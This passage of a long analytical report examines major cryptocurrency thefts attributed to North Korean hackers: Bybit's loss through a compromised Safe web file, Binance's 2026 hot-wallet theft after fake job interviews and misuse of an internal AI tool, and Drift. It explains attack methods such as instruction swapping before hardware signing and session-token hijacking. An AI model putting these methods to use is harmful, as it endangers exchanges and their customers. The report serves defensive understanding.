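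The first half of that prediction soon came true. The thieves moved ether to new addresses, which were free to create. The U.S. Treasury had listed three more addresses by 21 April and named another four on 6 May. It said Lazarus was using those four to launder the rest of the money, some of which had already gone through a mixer. The listings probably made the ether harder to sell, since large exchanges had good reason to refuse it, but they always came after the thieves had moved it.

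### Fewer people in the way

The hackers who broke into Bangladesh Bank failed to get most of the money because other banks stopped all but a few of the payments. They needed accounts and accomplices in Manila to collect the money that got through.

Ronin had only one approval step, and the thieves controlled enough signatures to pass it, so both withdrawals succeeded in full. The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank in 2016 got away with 8.5 per cent of what they tried to steal, and the Ronin thieves took about seven times that amount in dollars from the bridge. The Ronin thieves then had to turn it into spendable money while investigators watched the address, a problem the Bangladesh Bank thieves did not have in the same form.

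Sky Mavis had no bank it could ask to send the money back, as the African bank had done in 2016, so it promised to repay its users. In April 2022 it raised $150 million from investors, led by Binance, and added its own money. According to The Block, the company planned to start returning users' funds on 28 June, three months after the theft.

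## Bybit, 2025: 1.5 billion dollars through a supplier's software

The Ronin thieves had to obtain five signatures. At Bybit, which is based in Dubai, the thieves took more than twice as much money without stealing any keys. On 21 February 2025, they emptied one of its cold wallets of 401,347 ether, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group. They also took more than 110,000 tokens that represent ether their owners have locked up to help run Ethereum, according to Hacken, another security firm.

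This cold wallet was a multisignature wallet, a smart contract on Ethereum that released money once three of Bybit's signers had approved. It had no private key of its own, as the software company Curvegrid (2025) points out. The thieves broke into Safe, the company that ran Safe{Wallet}, a free web service Bybit used to propose transfers and collect the approvals.

### One developer's laptop

Safe hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate, and published preliminary findings on 6 March. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, one of Safe's developers downloaded a software project to his Apple laptop on 4 February. The project looked like a stock-investing simulator, but it contacted a web domain registered two days earlier and gave the thieves access to the laptop.

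Someone had probably talked him into downloading it. TraderTraitor hackers had previously approached developers at cryptocurrency exchanges on the messaging app Telegram and asked for help fixing the same kind of project. The thieves later deleted their malware and the laptop's record of typed commands, so it is unclear whether they used the same approach here.

The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access to its account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud service that hosted the website's files. Logging in required both a password and a second proof of identity. After a successful login, AWS gives the user's computer a session token, a temporary pass that stands in for both until it expires. The thieves took over the developer's active sessions, so they never had to pass the second check themselves.

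The hackers worked inside Safe's AWS account from 5 to 17 February and kept to the developer's working hours, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. They connected through a commercial relay service, from software that identified itself as Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. The developer used a Mac, so connections from Kali Linux should have looked odd, but nobody at Safe seems to have noticed.

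Richardson (2025) reported in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* that the thieves replaced a JavaScript file on Safe's website on 19 February at 15:29:25 UTC. JavaScript files contain programs that a browser downloads and runs when someone opens a web page, so anyone who opened Safe's page from then on ran the thieves' version.

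Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, in which the thief breaks into a supplier and reaches the real target through the supplier's product. The hackers had to break into Bangladesh Bank's and Sky Mavis's own systems to rob them, but they apparently didn't have to break into Bybit's, because its executives loaded the altered program when they opened a website they used routinely.

### A routine transfer on the screen

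On the evening of 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was at home in Singapore. He and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer of ether out of the cold wallet, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (Oman Observer, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times). Each signed with a hardware wallet, a small device that stores a private key and signs transactions without releasing the key.

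Rivas and colleagues worked out from the altered file what happened when a signer clicked to approve:

1. The code checked whether the transfer came from Bybit's wallet. If it didn't, the page behaved normally.
2. The code set the real instruction aside and sent a different one to the hardware wallet.
3. The signer approved on the device, which signed the thieves' instruction.
4. The code put the description of the real transfer back beside the new signature and passed both on, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

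After three rounds, the thieves had three valid signatures on an instruction that nobody at Bybit had knowingly approved. The contract accepted properly signed instructions from anyone, so the thieves submitted this one to Ethereum themselves.

A Safe wallet consists of two programs. One holds the funds and stores the address of the other, which contains the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. The thieves' instruction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the stored address with that of a program they had written. They could then empty the wallet without any further signatures, regardless of how much ether Bybit had meant to move that evening.

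Bybit's transaction set off the code at 14:13:35 UTC, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. The security firm CertiK says the wallet was drained at 14:16:11, less than three minutes later.

The hardware wallets worked as designed, and their small screens were the signers' last chance to notice the swap. Some models display the parts of an instruction before signing it. With others, the owner has to approve a string of characters on trust, which the industry calls blind signing. Rivas and colleagues don't know which kind of display Bybit's signers had, so they reproduced what the more detailed kind would have shown. The genuine and substituted instructions looked rather similar, and much of the content was long strings of digits and letters. The most important change was in the field for the type of operation, which contained a 1 where an ordinary ether transfer has a 0. Even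 that might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had deliberately signed an instruction with a 1 on 14 January, when it moved a different token.

In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices. That criticism is fair if the devices displayed those details. The thieves had also changed the destination and set the amount of ether to zero, so a signer who compared either one with the planned transfer would have had good reason to stop.

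### Three approvals and one source of information

Requiring three signatures protects an exchange against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it gives much less protection when all three signers get their information from the same source.

Suppose a thief has a one-in-ten chance of tampering with any given source of information. If three signers used three unrelated sources, the thief would have to corrupt all three, a one-in-a-thousand chance. If all the signers use the same website, the chance is one in ten, even if Bybit had required thirty signatures.

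The hardware wallets were separate from the website and from one another, so they could have restored some of the lost protection, depending on how well the signers could understand what the devices displayed. If each of the three signers had a 50 per cent chance of spotting the wrong instruction, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. If the display were so obscure that each had only a 2 per cent chance, all three would miss it about 94 per cent of the time.

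Thieves had deceived signers before. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists two earlier cases, the thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX in July 2024 and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital that October. The Block reported that the thieves at Radiant had compromised the developers' own laptops. On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits assumed that the thieves had again broken into several signers' devices. Forensic reports later showed that they had used an easier method, deceiving three executives by compromising one laptop at another company, Safe.

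Several remedies would have helped, but one popular suggestion, delaying large withdrawals, would have to cover changes to the wallet's rules as well. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, recommends in *The Bybit Heist* that exchanges use such delays to give staff time to review withdrawals. A delay triggered by the amount would have missed the thieves' instruction, because the amount was zero. And if the delay were one of the rules in the wallet's second program, the thieves would have removed it along with the rest.

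Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that can make ordinary transfers but can't run arbitrary outside programs. The hardware wallets could then have displayed each transfer in readable form, and the thieves' instruction would not have worked. They also suggest an internal service that checks each signed instruction against fixed policies, whatever the website displays.

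### Hidden for two days, public within minutes

The altered file was on Safe's website for nearly 47 hours before Bybit's transfer triggered it. It went unnoticed largely because it did nothing to almost everyone who loaded it. The Israeli security firm Sygnia, which Bybit had hired, found that the code acted on only two wallet addresses, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). One was Bybit's, and the other probably belonged to the thieves, who would have needed a wallet to practise on. Hacken says they tested the method three days before the theft.

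Safe's other users included the large cryptocurrency projects Chainlink, Aave and Starknet, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The thieves could have gone after some of those wallets too, but if they had used the code to rob a smaller user on 20 February, Safe would probably have found it before Bybit's executives next signed anything. The founder of the security company Phylax, who goes by Odysseas, told The Block that the thieves could have attacked anyone but waited for a very profitable target because a trick like this works only once.

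About two minutes after the instruction went through, the thieves put clean files back on Safe's website. According to the published times, they were emptying the wallet at around the same moment. DL News took the clean-up as a sign that they might have wanted to reuse the method. That is possible, but they would have had to keep their access to Safe while investigators looked for the cause of a $1.5 billion theft. They may instead have wanted to slow the investigation down.

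If so, they gained little. Browsers store copies of the files they download, and *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reported that Sygnia found the altered file on all three signers' computers. Public web archives had also happened to save Safe's files twice on 19 February, once before the change and once after it. Bybit was able to publish the explanation five days after the theft.

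The thieves made no comparable effort to hide the theft itself, which appeared on Ethereum's public ledger immediately, as the Ronin theft had. Half an hour after Zhou approved the transaction, Bybit's chief financial officer called him and said, "All of the ethereum is gone."

The thieves also acted as though they expected to be watched. Within minutes, they began swapping hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of stolen tokens for ordinary ether, according to The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit*. The tracing firm Elliptic explained that they hurried because the issuers of some tokens can freeze them, whereas nobody can freeze ether. The thieves then divided the ether among 50 wallets and, within a month, had converted most of it to bitcoin.

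### Safe, Bybit and the blame

Sygnia and a second firm, Verichains, both traced the theft to Safe's cloud account and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit had hired both firms, but Safe supported their conclusion against its own interest, confirming that the thieves had come in through its developer's machine. The companies disagreed mainly about the implications.

Safe emphasised that the investigators had found no vulnerabilities in its smart contracts or source code. This was accurate, but the thieves did not need a flaw in the source code, because they could alter the copy that the website delivered to users. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, complained that Safe was using "vague language to brush over the issues". He also asked how the thieves had got past the hardware wallets of several signers, which was a question for Bybit as much as for Safe. Safe acknowledged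 in a later report that the thieves had compromised the user interface, according to Ledger Insights.

Rivas and colleagues found a further weakness on Safe's side. The altered page sent Safe's server a signature that didn't match the accompanying description of the original transfer, and the server apparently accepted both anyway. Safe has since added a check for such mismatches. The check would have stopped the attack as carried out, but the thieves controlled the page and could have falsified the display in some other way.

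Bybit's critics asked why it was protecting so much money with a free tool. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the French company Ledger, said Safe's product suited hobbyists better than exchanges with billions in deposits. Ledger sells a competing system to companies, so he had a commercial interest in criticising Safe. By Zhou's account, the signers had also approved the instruction on Ledger devices. But Rivas and colleagues similarly conclude, on technical grounds, that the wallet could do far more than Bybit needed and so gave an attacker more to exploit. Rahul Rumalla, Safe's chief product officer, replied that some of the industry's largest organisations kept their funds in Safe's products and that his team had added new protections.

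Zhou more or less accepted the criticism. "I should have paid more attention on this area," he told The New York Times, and heise online's *Biggest theft in history* reports that he also said Bybit should have moved to a better system. The company was less forthcoming in its publicity. In June, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) still attributed the theft to a compromised outside service.

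Safe and Bybit were both at fault. Safe made it possible to change the website for every user through one developer's laptop, and Bybit let three executives approve an instruction they couldn't properly read for a wallet containing about $1.5 billion.

### How Bybit stayed open

Bybit held as much as $20 billion in customer deposits, so the thieves had taken about 7.5 per cent of the total. A company of that size could survive the loss, but it now owed customers more ether than it had, and many of them wanted their money back at once. They made more than 580,000 withdrawals over the weekend, and about $4 billion left the exchange.

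Other companies lent Bybit ether to fill the gap. Bitget, a rival exchange, sent 40,000 ether, worth roughly $100 million, without asking for interest or collateral. Within about a day, Zhou said short-term loans had covered nearly 80 per cent of the stolen amount, according to FXStreet (2025). Bybit also drew on its own reserves, and by Sunday night, two days after the theft, Zhou said it had closed the gap completely. He said the company had processed all the withdrawals within 12 hours.

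Bybit bore the loss itself and stayed open, and customers could withdraw their money in full the same weekend. Ronin's users had to wait three months for theirs. Andrew Lokenauth, a finance writer, predicted in Communications of the ACM that many victims of the Bybit theft would be left with significant losses, which is hard to reconcile with these withdrawals.

### Named in five hours, and again in five days

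At 19:09 UTC on the day of the theft, less than five hours after the wallet was emptied, the independent investigator ZachXBT submitted what the data firm Arkham called "definitive proof" that the Lazarus Group was responsible. According to The Block's *North Korea's Lazarus Group responsible for Bybit hack* (2025), he had analysed test transactions and connected wallets that the thieves had used before the theft. TRM Labs soon reached the same conclusion with "high confidence" because it had found substantial overlaps between the Bybit thieves' addresses and those from earlier North Korean thefts.

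This kind of attribution connects one theft to another. If money from two thefts ends up at the same address, the same people probably control both sums. ZachXBT found such a connection soon afterwards, when the thieves linked an address from the theft at the exchange BingX to the Bybit funds. According to Cyber Daily, he said this tied the Bybit theft to those at BingX and a third exchange, Phemex.

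The method has two weak points. A professional money launderer might mix the proceeds of unrelated clients, which would make two gangs look like one. And a link between Bybit and Phemex points to North Korea only if investigators were right about Phemex, so the attribution must at some stage rest on evidence from outside the ledger. The test transactions reduce the first problem because they were made before there was any money to launder. Safe and Mandiant investigated the break-in at Safe and attributed the attack to TraderTraitor, although the thieves had destroyed some of the traces there. The ledger evidence and the break-in evidence are unlikely to point to the same group by accident.

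The FBI named North Korea on 26 February, five days after the theft, and called the activity TraderTraitor. As with Ronin, it didn't publish its evidence. In its alert, the FBI listed about fifty Ethereum addresses that held or had held stolen assets, and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block transactions connected with them. It also said the thieves had already converted some of the assets and dispersed them across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

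## Binance, 2026: more than 6 billion dollars in a few hours

On the evening of 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance after gaining access to the system that signs withdrawals automatically. This meant they needed nobody's approval that day, whereas the Bybit thieves had to wait for three executives to approve a transfer.

Binance first suspected a single engineer's laptop. On 3 November it published an initial incident report describing a campaign that had begun in June and passed through three engineers' computers. "It was not a single isolated breach or a simple phishing incident," the company wrote, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026).

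### The infection Binance caught

Binance calls the three employees Engineers A, B and C. Engineer A was on the team responsible for the company's wallets and worked in DevOps, which means putting software into operation and keeping it running. In June he searched online for a popular AI coding tool. To install it he downloaded Homebrew, a program many Mac users rely on to install other software, but the hackers had tampered with the copy he got.

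The hackers advertised their version of Homebrew so that it appeared above the real one in a search engine, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). UNN's *Through a fake job interview*, citing Fortune, reports that Engineer A clicked on the advertisement instead of using the company's usual channels for software. Many other people search for Homebrew, so the hackers may have caught a member of the wallet team partly by luck.

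Binance's security staff noticed the problem, gave Engineer A a new computer and changed the affected passwords and other credentials. By then the hackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues on the wallet team were.

### A job interview in September

In September a man calling himself a project director contacted Engineer B, a software engineer, through a genuine job-hunting platform where his profile mentioned his experience at Binance. Company executives told journalists the platform was LinkedIn. Binance bars employees who don't deal with the public from having LinkedIn profiles, according to UNN, but a company representative declined to say whether Engineer B had broken the rule.

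The "project director" arranged two interviews. In the first, a live video call, a supposed human-resources representative showed Engineer B a social media account full of personal photographs and videos to win his trust, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?*. He then spoke on a chat app to the "chief executive" of a company that didn't exist, who told him near the end to download an assignment onto his work computer. Employers often give programmers coding tests, so the request would have seemed normal, although he had no good reason to do the test on a Binance machine. The assignment contained malware that connected to the hackers' server and erased evidence of what it was doing.

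Someone had apparently fooled an engineer at Sky Mavis in much the same way more than four years earlier, and governments had warned about fake recruiters ever since. Binance said this approach was more convincing than any it had seen before, and that its security software had missed the malware, which it called "zero-day". Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware and accused Binance of using the term to avoid blame. He has a point, because a zero-day is normally a flaw that a software maker doesn't yet know about, and the hackers needed no such flaw if Engineer B ran their program himself.

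### Binance's own AI tool

On 20 October the hackers used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers. One belonged to Engineer A, whose machine Binance had replaced in June. The other belonged to Engineer C, a software engineer who also worked on the wallets.

The AI tool is the newest and least explained part of the story. Binance did not say what the tool was or how the hackers used it to take over the laptops, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the hackers as exploiting a flaw in it. Binance's own phrase was "compromised internal AI tooling", which could also mean that the hackers gained control of a tool that was working as designed. Companies often connect such tools to their code,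 documents and internal systems, so an intruder who takes over one employee's account may be able to reach more through the tool than the employee's own permissions allow. That would explain why the hackers wanted it, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether it happened here.

Binance says the hackers got onto the first two computers by deceiving the people who used them, although many people initially assumed that they had used AI to break in. AI had a smaller role in Binance's account. The hackers exploited one engineer's wish for an AI coding tool in June and misused the company's own tool in October.

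The hackers found a digital pass, called a token, on Engineer A's computer. It let its holder deploy containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The hackers could therefore use it to start their own program on Binance's servers.

They waited nine days to use it. On 29 October they logged in to Engineer C's computer with credentials stolen from Engineer A, deployed a container and ran the program that started the theft.

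### Signatures without the keys

A hot wallet has to pay customers at any hour, so an exchange can't have an executive approve each withdrawal and uses a signing service instead. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains that the service checks each request against the exchange's policies and then signs it with the wallet's key. The key stays inside the service, which returns only the signature. Anyone who gets a false request past the service therefore receives a valid signature, which the blockchain will accept.

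The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank ten years earlier had done something similar, when the bank's own system authenticated their payment orders. In both cases the money was stolen even though the secret keys apparently never left the victim's systems. Binance has found no sign that its private keys leaked.

The policy checks should have stopped the false requests. Richard Teng, one of Binance's two chief executives, said the hackers had manipulated the approval system so that the transfers avoided the normal controls, according to The Straits Times' *Binance seeks to shore up confidence after record US$6.3 billion heist*. His statement does not explain why the service would sign for a program that had skipped the checks.

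TRM Labs had concluded from the public ledgers that the thieves controlled the signing system. On Ethereum they used a feature that lets an account's owner authorise a program to move its contents, and they might have got that authorisation by tricking someone. But a single deceptive request on Ethereum couldn't have produced the ordinary signed transfers that Binance's wallets on nine other blockchains sent them in the same short period.

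The ledgers alone don't rule out that the thieves had copied the keys, because a signature looks the same whoever requested it. Their use of a lasting authorisation on Ethereum is a slight clue that they hadn't. It would have been more useful to them if they only had access to the signing service, because it would still work after Binance shut them out. With a copied key, they could have kept signing for as long as they liked. They may also have chosen the method because it let their program empty the wallet in bulk.

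### Twenty minutes, then three and a half hours

The thieves rehearsed the theft. From 28 October, according to Elliptic, a newly created address received three payments of 0.1 ether, worth about $700 in total. The payments came through Tornado Cash, a mixer, which pools and redistributes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. On the day of the theft, the thieves tried an early version of their program on two wallets and the final version on another.

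Most of the times below come from Crypto Valley Journal. The time of the last transfer comes from Binance's report, as cited in Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*.

| Time on 29 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 16:00 | The thieves put the final version of their program on Ethereum and rehearse with it |
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five Binance wallets send 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, to one address |
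| Shortly after 20:10 | Wallets on Solana and Optimism send 970,500 SOL and about 44.2 million OP |
| 20:20 | The bitcoin hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion; a wallet on Tron loses 612.7 million of Tether's dollar coins within two minutes |
| 20:24 | The thieves' program empties a hot wallet on Ethereum |
| About 23:05 | More money leaves on Avalanche and Polygon |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, 2,961.9 ether, goes through |

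Most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes. The last transfer, of about $6.6 million, came three hours and 51 minutes after the first.

Binance noticed the theft far sooner than Sky Mavis, which had taken six days to notice its own. An internal alert reached Binance's staff a quarter of an hour after the theft began, at about the time the bitcoin left. The XRP taken in the opening minutes was less than 5 per cent of the eventual loss, so there was still a great deal to save. But the Ethereum transfer came four minutes after the bitcoin one, and hardly anyone can read an alert, understand it and shut down a payment system in that time. Only an automatic limit on what the service would sign could have worked fast enough. Either Binance had no such limit for these transfers or the thieves got around it.

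Binance then suspended withdrawals, but the authorisations the thieves had obtained on Ethereum were already on the public ledger and didn't depend on Binance's withdrawal system. Even switching off the hot wallet services didn't cancel them. Staff had to work out how to revoke them and then do so through further Ethereum transactions. Meanwhile, the thieves took more money as new deposits arrived, according to Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. They had sent the instruction for the final transfer some time before 23:56, but it had been waiting for confirmation by the network.

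People watching the blockchains had been reporting a hack for several hours before Binance confirmed one, as Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) noted. The company's early messages were not entirely consistent, since it insisted that "user funds are completely safe" but also promised to cover all losses.

### What the theft cost

Binance puts the loss at about $6.34 billion. TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion on ten blockchains. Elliptic counted $6.43 billion on eleven, pricing each coin at the moment it moved. Chainalysis's early estimate was $5.912 billion, and the FBI says only "more than $6 billion". Binance's figure and Elliptic's differ by less than 1.5 per cent, which the extra blockchain and the changing prices could easily explain. The $9 billion in some Australian headlines is the same loss in Australian dollars.

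It was more than four times the size of the Bybit theft by most of these counts, and almost four times by Chainalysis's early estimate. Elliptic called it "almost certainly the single-largest-known theft of any kind". It made up about half of the $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency that TRM Labs attributes to North Korean hackers since 2017.

The thieves took all this from the working balance in Binance's hot wallets. Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said that $3 billion was about 2 per cent of the company's total user assets and public reserves. On that basis the whole theft came to a little over 4 per cent, a smaller share than Bybit lost. Binance seems to have kept most of its money outside its hot wallets, but it is the world's largest exchange, and the thieves still took about four times the amount stolen from Bybit.

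Other companies froze nearly half of the stolen money, but Binance had to compensate its customers without waiting to recover any of it. It set aside company funds to replace the stolen coins and had replaced 98 per cent of them by value by 3 November. The rest were thinly traded coins that were harder to buy.

Binance began reopening withdrawals in phases on 1 November. Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) dates the resumption to 26 November, with some blockchains still unavailable, but that may be the date of a later phase. Bybit's customers had been able to withdraw throughout its own hack. Binance drew on its emergency fund for users to cover the loss. In early December the fund held $500 million, half its target, and Teng gave no date for refilling it.

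### The case against TraderTraitor

TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor "with high confidence" on 30 October, and Chainalysis reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes a post in which TRM gave some of its reasons. The thieves had started preparing well in advance, paid for the preparations with small sums from Tornado Cash, and collected signatures to use in one burst. TRM had seen these features in earlier thefts linked to North Korea, and it compared the attack with those on Bybit and on KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project robbed in April 2026.

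These similarities are suggestive but not very strong evidence by themselves. Anyone can use Tornado Cash, and security firms had described the Bybit theft in enough detail for other thieves to learn from it. TRM also found that the Bybit thieves had moved much of the money through bridges, whereas the Binance thieves made large swaps through market makers (firms that trade in bulk) and borrowed ether against stolen coins. TRM said it had also relied on intelligence from outside the ledgers, which could be much better evidence, but outsiders can't judge it.

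The FBI, working with the Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators, named North Korea as responsible on 31 October. It listed 628 addresses linked to the theft, 608 of them on Ethereum, whereas it had listed about fifty after the Bybit theft. But it didn't publish its evidence against North Korea, as Monitorul de Galati pointed out in *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord în jaful de 6,3 miliarde* (2026). It also didn't name any individuals or establish how the thieves had got in, according to International Business Times UK.

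Three days later, Binance published an account of the fake interviews that fits the accusation. North Korean hackers have run long campaigns of this kind, including one researchers call Operation Dream Job. But Binance hasn't tied the theft to any of them, and it cites the FBI on who was responsible.

North Korea was probably responsible, since two tracing firms and the FBI all blamed it and the break-in followed a familiar pattern. They may not have reached that conclusion independently, because all three could study the same ledgers and the firms published their views before the FBI did. North Korea rejects the accusation, and the public evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence in the affidavit on the Bangladesh Bank theft.

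### What depends on Binance's word

Anyone can check the transfers, amounts and times on the public ledgers, as TRM and Elliptic did. Binance is the only source for almost everything about the months before, including the June infection, the interviews, the use of the AI tool, the stolen token and the claim that no keys leaked. The company called its findings initial and promised that independent security firms would review them. In an interview published on 2 December, Teng said Binance had hired outside firms to audit its systems, but the company has not said when they will finish, according to Financial Watch.

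The reviewers may not be able to settle everything, because the malware deleted evidence of its activity. Binance also has an obvious interest in presenting the hackers as exceptionally skilled. Changpeng Zhao, its co-founder and majority shareholder, was blunter than the company's executives, calling some of the details "embarrassing" and saying serious security failures must have occurred. He also suggested that the hackers had targeted hundreds of employees over many months or even years, which would mean the report covers only the attempts that worked.

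Still, much of the report doesn't flatter Binance. Binance volunteered that it had found the hackers on a wallet engineer's computer four months before the theft, an admission unlikely from a company that wanted only to protect its reputation.

### Why the clean-up in June was not enough

By ordinary standards, Binance handled the June infection well. It found the malware, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, which made anything the hackers had copied from the machine much less useful. But the hackers still knew who ran the wallets, and so whose computer to target for new credentials. Engineer A kept the same job, and when the hackers reached his computer again in October, it held a credential for the company's servers. Binance had presumably issued it since June or left it in place for his work.

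It is hard to say how much this knowledge mattered. Once the hackers controlled Engineer B's computer, they might have found the wallet team by looking through the company's directory and messages. But Binance treats the June infection as the start of the campaign, and the knowledge would at least have saved the hackers some searching, which carries a risk of detection.

Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many involving fake interviews or tampered software (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026). Michael Barnhart of DTEX said this showed the company was "just getting barraged". Suppose an exchange faces 60 such attempts in a year and has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the chance of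 stopping each attempt is 97 per cent, that figure rises to about 84 per cent.

An exchange under this much pressure has to assume that hackers will sometimes control an employee's laptop. Liam Salsi of the firm Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction, and he recommended dividing up systems and assets. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra called for tighter limits on what employees can download and on the permissions they hold. Limits on downloads might have stopped the infections in June and September, but limits on permissions matter more for preventing the theft itself. If the exchange had required a second person to approve any new program that could reach the signing service, Engineer A's token would not have been enough.

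Binance says it has closed the entry points, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened its control over employees' devices and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. It has also strengthened the risk controls on its wallet services, though it doesn't say in its public description whether these include a second approval or a cap on how much the service will sign.

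## What the thieves hid and what they let be seen

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank, Ronin, Bybit and Binance hid carefully until they had moved the money. After that they made much less effort to hide. With each theft, the United States has taken less time to accuse North Korea.

| Theft | Sum taken | Time inside before the theft | Time until the victim noticed | Time until the US accused North Korea |
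|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $81 million | About 11 months | A few days | About 31 months |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | Unknown, probably under 3 months | 6 days | 22 days |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | 17 days, at its supplier Safe | About half an hour | 5 days |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | 4 to 8 weeks | 15 minutes | 2 days |

The times the hackers spent inside each company's systems are approximate. The figure for Binance runs from September, when the hackers infected Engineer B's computer, because the company had caught the infection in June. The estimate for Ronin assumes that the hackers got in after fake recruiters approached Sky Mavis's staff in early 2022.

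An intruder loses much more if the victim finds him before the transfer than after it. If Binance had discovered Engineer B's infected computer on 28 October, the thieves would probably have left with nothing. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion once the transfers had begun, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion.

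The hackers went to much trouble to hide the theft itself only at Bangladesh Bank, where they needed to hide it for just a long weekend. A theft on a public blockchain can't be hidden even that long. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* describes how Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit security group SEAL, was in a group chat when somebody posted about strange transactions at Binance. She contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m. New York time, 33 minutes after the first transfer. Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, had learned of the trouble from posts on X only a few minutes earlier.

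### Six months of meetings with Drift

Most of the Binance money was gone in 20 minutes, but a theft earlier that year shows that taking the money is only a small part of the work. On 1 April 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift, an exchange that runs on the Solana blockchain, according to The Hacker News.

The operation began in the autumn of 2025, when people claiming to work for a trading company approached Drift's contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference. They met the contributors again at industry events in several countries over the next six months. According to Drift's account in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, the people its contributors met were not North Korean. They understood Drift's product and had employment histories and professional contacts that could survive a background check.

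The supposed traders discussed strategy with Drift in a Telegram group for months. Around the turn of the year they opened a vault on the exchange, which meant filling in forms about their plans and depositing more than $1 million. The deposit was about 0.35 per cent of what the thieves later took.

Drift suspects that the traders infected its contributors' devices through a software project they had shared, a wallet app they wanted tested, or both. One contributor copied the project, which probably ran malicious code as soon as someone opened the folder. Another installed the app. Around the time of the theft, the traders deleted the malware and the whole Telegram chat.

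Michael Barnhart of DTEX, some of whose colleagues took part in the investigation, told The Record that three men had fronted the operation. People close to the case thought two of them hadn't realised what they were getting into. The third had wiped his Telegram accounts, which suggested that he knew. Barnhart compared this to the 2017 killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother, when two women sprayed him with a nerve agent, believing they were on a prank show.

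Drift has only "medium confidence" in blaming UNC4736, a North Korean group that researchers track under a different name from TraderTraitor. It traced the funds used to stage and test the theft to the people who had robbed Radiant Capital in 2024, and it found that some of the fake identities overlapped with known North Korean activity. The security firm CrowdStrike says the group usually makes smaller thefts at a steady pace, so this one would be unusually ambitious for it.

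### Old habits after each accusation

The best evidence that North Korea accepts exposure is how little its hackers have changed after each accusation.

The hackers were still posing as recruiters when they broke into Binance, despite many public warnings and more than four years after they had apparently used the same ruse at Sky Mavis. At Drift, they reused some of their fake identities.

Their handling of the money has changed somewhat more. According to the FBI's statement on Binance, quoted in Financial Express, they converted the stolen assets mainly into ether, as they had at first after Bybit. This time they relied less on bridges. Greig reports that they used about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, reaching 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days of continuous work. Moving the money this way makes it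 harder to catch but does little to hide that it came from Binance.

The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators recognise North Korean hackers partly by their habits. If the same hackers had also robbed an exchange using new malware, new identities and wallets unconnected to any earlier theft, investigators might well have blamed a criminal gang. The thefts that researchers attribute to North Korea are therefore bound to resemble one another.

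### What the hackers still conceal

The hackers also destroy a good deal of evidence, which is useful to them even if they don't mind the FBI naming them. Deleting malware and altered files, as they did at Binance and Safe, mainly conceals how they got in. This helps them stay on a network until they are ready and perhaps use the same method on someone else, and it would do so even if every victim knew immediately that North Korea was to blame.

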